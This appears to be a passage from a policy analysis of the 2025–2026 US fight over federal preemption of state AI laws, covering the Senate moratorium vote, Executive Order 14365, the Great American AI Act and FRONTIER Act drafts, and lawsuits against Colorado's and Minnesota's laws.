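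Blackburn also said the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Child safety groups, the Writers Guild of America East, and bereaved parents had fought it. Kak had described to the House the death of Sewell Setzer, the son of one of those parents, Megan Garcia. Garcia said in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the moratorium would let AI companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

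The ban survived the Byrd rule, which many had expected to block it. Republicans held 53 seats and a tied vote defeats an amendment, so striking the ban required four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported doing so. Josh Hawley of Missouri had planned his own amendment to remove the ban, Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed the ban as federal overreach, and Collins joined the amendment to strike it. Blackburn would have been the fourth. This count is rough, since other senators might have moved either way under pressure.

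Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, suggested that the administration may have given up the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill by Independence Day, according to Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat in MIT Technology Review*. The bill passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could not have lost another vote over AI.

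The 99 to 1 result is therefore weak evidence of how many senators reject preemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the blog post, called the vote a "procedural effort by leadership" to reunite Republicans after the deal failed, and said opponents had really won very narrowly. Chilson sympathized with the moratorium, so he had a motive to play down the defeat. But Cruz had tried to avoid a recorded vote, and then voted to strike the provision he had championed. Even Blackburn wanted states to keep their powers only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy.

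Many people opposed the ban, and no evidence found so far isolates the effect of Kak's testimony. The House passed the ban the day after hearing it. Blackburn argued on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to act while states had acted. This closely resembled Kak's argument, but many opponents were making it by then, and Blackburn was also concerned about Tennessee's musicians. The blog post says that all the important opposition was Republican. That leaves out the 47 votes Democrats could supply, but those votes were hardly in doubt, and an appeal from a Republican governor was more likely to change a Republican senator's mind than testimony from the AI Now Institute.

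Kak saw the outcome as a sign of wider political change, telling MIT Technology Review, in remarks the AI Now Institute reposted, that "a much broader and more diverse coalition" had formed in support of AI regulation generally. The claim about the coalition's breadth is well supported. Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the ban's opponents. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Thierer, who supported the ban, also saw a new populist movement at work, though he thought it wanted to destroy the technology sector.

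People could oppose the ban on state laws without supporting regulation in general. Kak acknowledged that "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" but harder to say what the coalition did want. Blackburn was waiting for a federal law that would override state laws, while Kak wanted one that would let states set stricter rules.

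## Federal standards and orders proposed since the vote

Three weeks before the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, Kak and two AI Now colleagues were already warning about what might come after it. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued on 10 June that a weak federal law could be "as harmful as no regulation itself" if it also stopped states from setting stricter rules.

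### The warning about a weak federal law

The article was partly a reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times and called for a federal standard based on transparency. Brennan and colleagues agreed that AI companies should have to disclose more, because the industry "gains its power from information asymmetries". They wanted companies along the whole supply chain to be required to disclose information the public could use, especially about AI in schools, workplaces and hospitals.

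They disagreed with Amodei about whether disclosure was enough. They thought a federal law that required some basic disclosures and barred stricter state rules would freeze regulation at a level the industry could accept. Their main precedent was a Washington State law, passed with Microsoft's backing after calls grew in 2019 to ban police use of facial recognition and several technology companies went from resisting regulation to supporting it. They described the law as providing for optional audits and consultation but no ban on police use. They also pointed to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision in a California bill.

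These examples are decent evidence that companies support weak rules to prevent strong ones, but they don't show that a weak law is as bad as none. Washington's law was a state law and involved no federal ceiling. A disclosure law that leaves the states free to act is surely better than nothing, even by the authors' account, since they call disclosure necessary and urgent. Their argument therefore depends on the ceiling and on how much the states would have done without it.

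Brennan and colleagues proposed four policies: bright-line rules against the worst uses of AI, testing before and during use, data minimization, and stronger antitrust enforcement. Together with the argument about ceilings, the list offers a fair way to judge any federal standard by how many of the four policies it includes and whether it stops states from adopting the rest.

### The defense bill and the executive order

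Republicans returned to preemption in November 2025, when they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Like the moratorium, it would have expressly preempted state laws by statute. Congress passes a defense bill every year and the Byrd rule does not apply to it, but the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone.

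In a letter dated 20 November, Senator Ed Markey urged fellow Democrats to stand together against the provision (Sen. Markey's office, 2025). By then Trump had endorsed the idea. The bill's text came out on 7 December without the provision, according to a later coalition letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*.

Four days later, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws. A draft had leaked in November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The order cannot repeal any state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives a president no power to preempt state AI laws by order, and that Congress has not delegated that power.

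The order therefore works indirectly. It directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. A judge can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, but the task force has to prove its case against each law separately. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and deny them part of their federal broadband money, which revives the Senate's funding condition from June.

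The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to develop a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI, and the FTC to explain when state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs" might count as deceptive. *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation*, by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the order, describes both instructions. A federal regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, and EPIC noted that the order did not specify any such authority for the disclosure standard.

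### The White House framework

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the proposal would also shield developers from lawsuits and create no new federal rulemaking agency. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

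AI Now had criticized the framework before it appeared. Its guidance for officials dealing with data centers, *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, urged them to oppose "weak and industry-written federal standards that effectively function as a moratorium". It cited the June 2025 article and told them to scrutinize the coming proposal. A companion page, *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, says the administration also wanted to override local authority over data center permits. Neither page names an individual author.

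Judging by the published summary, the framework is close to what the authors feared. A shield against lawsuits would remove an existing protection, and supporters of the 2025 moratorium had relied on general liability law to fill the gap that blocking state AI rules would leave.

In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, accused White House adviser David Sacks of trying to block a child safety bill in Utah.

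### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium at the 2025 hearing, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had opposed it, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Like the moratorium, the draft would have expressly preempted state laws, but it would also have replaced them with a federal law.

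Large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, also lists mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. Mandatory audits are a clear improvement on Washington State's optional ones, and they would partly provide the testing that Brennan and colleagues wanted. But they concern catastrophes, while the article was mostly about AI in ordinary life. The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention data minimization or antitrust.

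The draft left states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI. Nebraska could still have enforced its law on medical claims, and most of the other laws Kak defended in 2025 would probably have survived. The main losses would have been disclosure requirements. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would preempt: AB 2013, which makes developers disclose training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. Kak had told the House that small companies needed to know about training data. The draft would have stopped states from requiring this kind of disclosure, which Kak and Amodei both broadly supported.

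Sources disagree about whether the draft would override state laws on the most advanced models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not override Illinois's SB 315, while the coalition letter says supporters presented the draft as a federal replacement for that law and its counterparts in California and New York. The letter is more convincing, because those laws regulate developers and the sponsors openly aimed their next bill at all three.

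The sponsors argued that one national rule would help American companies compete. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office. Trahan stressed accountability for the most powerful systems. The case for a national rule is strongest for model development, for the reasons Frazier gave in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (September 2025), a think tank with no stake in the draft, had already taken a similar view. It thought Congress could sensibly begin with national security risks, but that universal preemption was "likely unnecessary for now".

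More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause from the bipartisan draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Two days later, more than 130 organizations sent congressional leaders the coalition letter, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). AI Now was one of the signatories.

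The signatories' best argument was that development and use are hard to separate. A state law forbidding chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon seems to regulate what a product does, but a company might have to train its model differently to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The signatories recalled that critics of AB 1064, a California child safety bill about the use of AI, had made a similar complaint. They feared that a state attorney general with a small budget would give up rather than spend years in court.

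The signatories went too far in claiming that training is "the only way" to make a model safe. Companies can also filter a chatbot's answers or keep children off the service, although the signatories are right that companies treat filters as a weak last defense. A court might have read "targeting the development" narrowly, but nobody could have been sure in advance. Bullock found the same problem with the phrase "generally applicable". The letter's examples of self-driving car laws are weaker, because those laws set conditions for putting a car on the road and so regulate use.

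The coalition asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on, and said Congress should not remove state laws until it offered far stronger protections in each area. That wording leaves a little room for preemption if the federal law is strong enough.

Searches have found no statement by Kak personally on the defense bill, the executive order, the framework or the draft. The closest is an earlier reply to Obernolte, which AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry* reposted during the fight over the moratorium. Kak said the patchwork of state laws was hardly as daunting as he claimed, because the broadest ones mostly required companies to disclose when they used AI. That argument applies less well to the 2026 debate, since several states now regulate how companies develop the most advanced models.

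### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report serious safety incidents and publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A company that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest companies must also hire a federally licensed organization to assess their safety measures continuously.

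The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This partly answers the coalition's complaint that the June draft would not have kept any dangerous product off the market. But the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so a chatbot that contributed to one teenager's suicide would not meet the definition.

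States could still act in such a case, because the bill preserves laws that protect minors, generally applicable laws, and rules on how businesses use AI. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It contains no data minimization or antitrust rules, but it does not stop states from adopting them. By the test in the June 2025 article, the FRONTIER Act is much less harmful than the moratorium, and the article's objection applies mainly to those three areas.

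The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The dates and duties below come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
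| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws differ but do not obviously conflict, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. This supports the coalition's claim that states had harmonized their laws, though the company still has to track three sets of definitions and three regulators. The FRONTIER Act would arguably be stronger than the laws it replaced, with continuous assessment and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. States would mainly lose the power to pass stricter laws later if the federal rules proved too weak.

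Trahan has since moved toward the critics. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a summary she published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. That would answer most of Brennan and colleagues' objection, but someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law might set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents.

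Congress has passed none of these proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sources found so far don't establish whether this year's defense bill would preempt state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, when unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Axios wrote in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework and not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

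### The court fight over Colorado's law

The executive order had its clearest effect in Colorado. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, calls this the task force's first victory. But Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits, so the judge's order probably formalized the state's agreement without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

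Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It relies mostly on notices about automated decisions, and EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Kak had defended the old law, including its impact assessments. The new law is closer to the disclosure-only approach that Kak and the other authors had called inadequate, and this time a state adopted it without any federal statute.

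The lawsuit probably hastened the change, but Polis and the law's sponsor had wanted a weaker version well before it was filed. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, that xAI's case was continuing, and that enforcement remained suspended. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October.

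The FTC took until 1 July to ask for comments on a draft policy statement, in which it argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Minnesota resisted more successfully. It banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, which is the kind of bright-line rule Kak wants. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that xAI sued on free speech grounds and that the Justice Department supported the suit. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months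 to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, and the free speech question remains open.

### Whether pressure alone has stopped state laws

Even supporters of preemption doubt that lawsuits will be enough. In a commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Jung concedes that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time" and favors action by Congress.

Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were regulating AI more. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month. Some legislators said the pressure had encouraged them. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, told Pluribus News that "we really have a mandate now" to regulate the technology.

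The pressure may have worked better on Republicans. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes White House efforts to influence Republicans in Florida and Utah, who have more reason than Democrats in New York to avoid a fight with Trump. Levy also found that legislators had moved from broad bills, such as those making developers responsible for biased systems, to narrower ones. But governors had vetoed or derailed many of the broad bills because they thought them too hard on the industry, and Virginia's governor had done so before Trump signed the order. Federal pressure may therefore have contributed to the change, but it was probably not the main reason.
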